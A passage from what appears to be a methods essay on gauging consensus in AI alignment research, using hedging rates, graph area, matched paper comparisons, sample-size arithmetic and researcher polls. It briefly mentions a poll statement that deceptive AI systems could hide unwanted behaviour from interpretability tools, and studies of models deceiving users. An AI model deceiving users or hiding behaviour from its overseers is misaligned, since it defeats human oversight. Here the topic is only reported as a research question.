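A fixed word list would do badly on these texts. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) has a list for studying arguments by language models, with separate groups for words such as "may" and "perhaps", expressions of personal doubt, contrasts such as "however", and words such as "often" and "usually". It matches "whereas" in both abstracts, "however" in one, and "often" in the other, in Zhu's phrase "more often than", but none of these words hedges a claim. It also misses all the hedges in the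 table. The list that *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?* (2025) used on peer reviews from AI conferences does contain "argue" and "claim", but it also includes the boosters "clearly" and "certainly" as hedges.

The conceptual abstract has the higher hedge rate, as predicted, but the difference could easily be chance. One hedge more or less would change its rate by 3.7 per 1,000 words. If hedges occurred at random at the same underlying rate in both abstracts, the first would contain at most one of the four hedges about 24 per cent of the time. Two abstracts illustrate the method but are too few to show how alignment writing in general would score.

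### A fairer comparison

A fair survey would compare alignment papers with other machine-learning papers shaped by the same editors and fashions.

1. Choose a few conferences and years, and identify the alignment papers in each.
2. Pair each alignment paper with another paper from the same conference and year, matching experiments with experiments and theory with theory.
3. Measure graph area in the main text only, because some authors put dozens of extra graphs in an appendix.
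4. Count hedges in the same sections of both papers, using coders who don't know the purpose of the comparison.
5. Score essays, forum posts and system cards separately, each against similar texts on other subjects.

Enough papers exist for the matching. *Whose Safety?* (2026) collected 69,290 abstracts from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Abstracts would be enough for a limited hedge count, but measuring graph area requires the full papers. Kirchner and colleagues gathered about 28,000 texts from LessWrong, a general discussion site closely linked to the Alignment Forum. The texts on subjects other than alignment could serve as the comparison group for forum posts.

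Deciding which papers are about alignment is harder. Kirchner and colleagues trained a program to tell alignment papers from other papers that these cited. Given one of each, it would rate the alignment paper higher about three times in four. Mistakes in sorting make the two groups look more alike than they are. If only 80 per cent of the papers labelled as alignment really were, and 5 per cent of the comparison papers were also about alignment, then

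observed difference = (.80 − .05) × true difference

provided that the mislabelled papers are typical of their own group. A quarter of the difference would disappear. Having two people read the abstracts would probably work better, at least for a sample of a few hundred.

A few hundred papers should be enough. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent level, each group needs about

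n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

papers. With a standard deviation of 4.5 hedges per 1,000 words, as in Hu and Cao's articles, detecting a difference of 1.5 would take about 141 papers in each group. If graph shares within a field had a standard deviation of .10, detecting a difference of .03 would take about 174. These calculations ignore the pairing, which would reduce the numbers if paired papers resembled each other.

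### What alignment researchers agree on

The survey would then need a measure of agreement that doesn't come from the texts. The most recent one found is CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, a set of opinion polls on disputed questions. CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning) is a research group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings. It asked a panel of 14 researchers to rate 14 statements from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). It then put the same statements and one more to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, who cast 1,444 votes in all.

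One statement was that deceptive AI systems would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools, which are used to understand a model by examining its internal workings. The forum voters mostly agreed (84 per cent), but the panel was split, with an average of only +0.4 and a standard deviation of 2.6.

The panel disagreed most about the statement that, for additional work on AI, reducing the risk of suffering on a vast scale matters more than reducing the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. The standard deviation was 3.2, the same as if the answers were spread evenly over all 11 points. On average the panel leaned towards agreement (+1.2) and the forum voters towards disagreement (−1.2).

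Forum voters agreed much more that work on preventing vast suffering is not going well. Only 3 of 73 thought that it was making good progress and was on track. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, an older survey, also reports that researchers generally doubted the field's current work was on track to solve alignment. These results show some consensus, but it would be odd to call a field hard because its members agree that it hasn't succeeded.

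The polls are a weak measure of what alignment researchers as a whole believe. A commenter pointed out that about five of the 14 panel members seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or the possible sentience of AI systems, and CaML accepted the criticism. Respondents also interpreted words such as "suffering" and "neglected" differently, so some of the apparent disagreement may be about what the words mean. A vote near zero could come from someone with a considered middle position or someone who had no idea.

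The larger problem is that the polls mostly covered priorities and forecasts, whereas graphs and hedges are supposed to reflect consensus on findings, methods and standards. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, has the same limitation. It found that 77 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but a person can accept that and reject every published result on how to reduce them. It would be better to ask specialists whether they accept particular experimental findings and would trust particular tests, then compare their answers with the papers on those findings and tests.

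In *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked about research priorities in AI reliability and security, experts disagreed more about areas that put safety mechanisms into practice than about areas that evaluate risks. If graphs and hedging follow consensus, experimental papers on evaluation should have more graphs and fewer hedges than experimental papers on safety mechanisms. This would be only a rough test, because the experts were rating how promising each area was.

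### Shared methods or the habits of machine learning

Suppose the matched comparison found a graph share of .12 in both experimental alignment papers and other machine-learning papers. The simplest explanation would be that researchers who trained in machine learning and submit to its conferences tend, out of habit, to write papers that look like machine-learning papers, whatever they think of one another's conclusions.

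The same result could also reflect real agreement on methods. A leaderboard like the one for the automated researchers is useful only to people who accept its tests as a fair way to compare solutions. Alignment researchers can agree on such methods even if they borrowed them from machine learning. The matched comparison can't measure this agreement, because it removes whatever the two groups have in common.

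*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) gives some support to the idea of shared methods. Starting from four highly cited papers on training models with human preferences, it scored 94 influential papers by hand to describe what it calls the dominant paradigm of value in AI research. But papers can share a training method without sharing a goal. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, annotators labelled 69 papers as not clearly stating what the AI system should be aligned with, more than the 62 they labelled as aiming at safety. Kirchner and colleagues warned that papers with similar wording may use different methods, and noted that some researchers think alignment has yet to find its paradigm.

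Experiments published only on forums could help separate the explanations, because no conference template or reviewer requires a graph there. If these posts had as many graphs as conference papers, conference rules could not explain the graphs, although the authors' training still could.

What the graphs show would be more informative than how much space they fill. Ten teams studying whether models deceive their users might each fill an eighth of their pages with graphs, whether they all plotted the same measure of deception or each invented its own. They would probably share a method if they used the same measure, but otherwise they might have little in common except the habit of drawing graphs.
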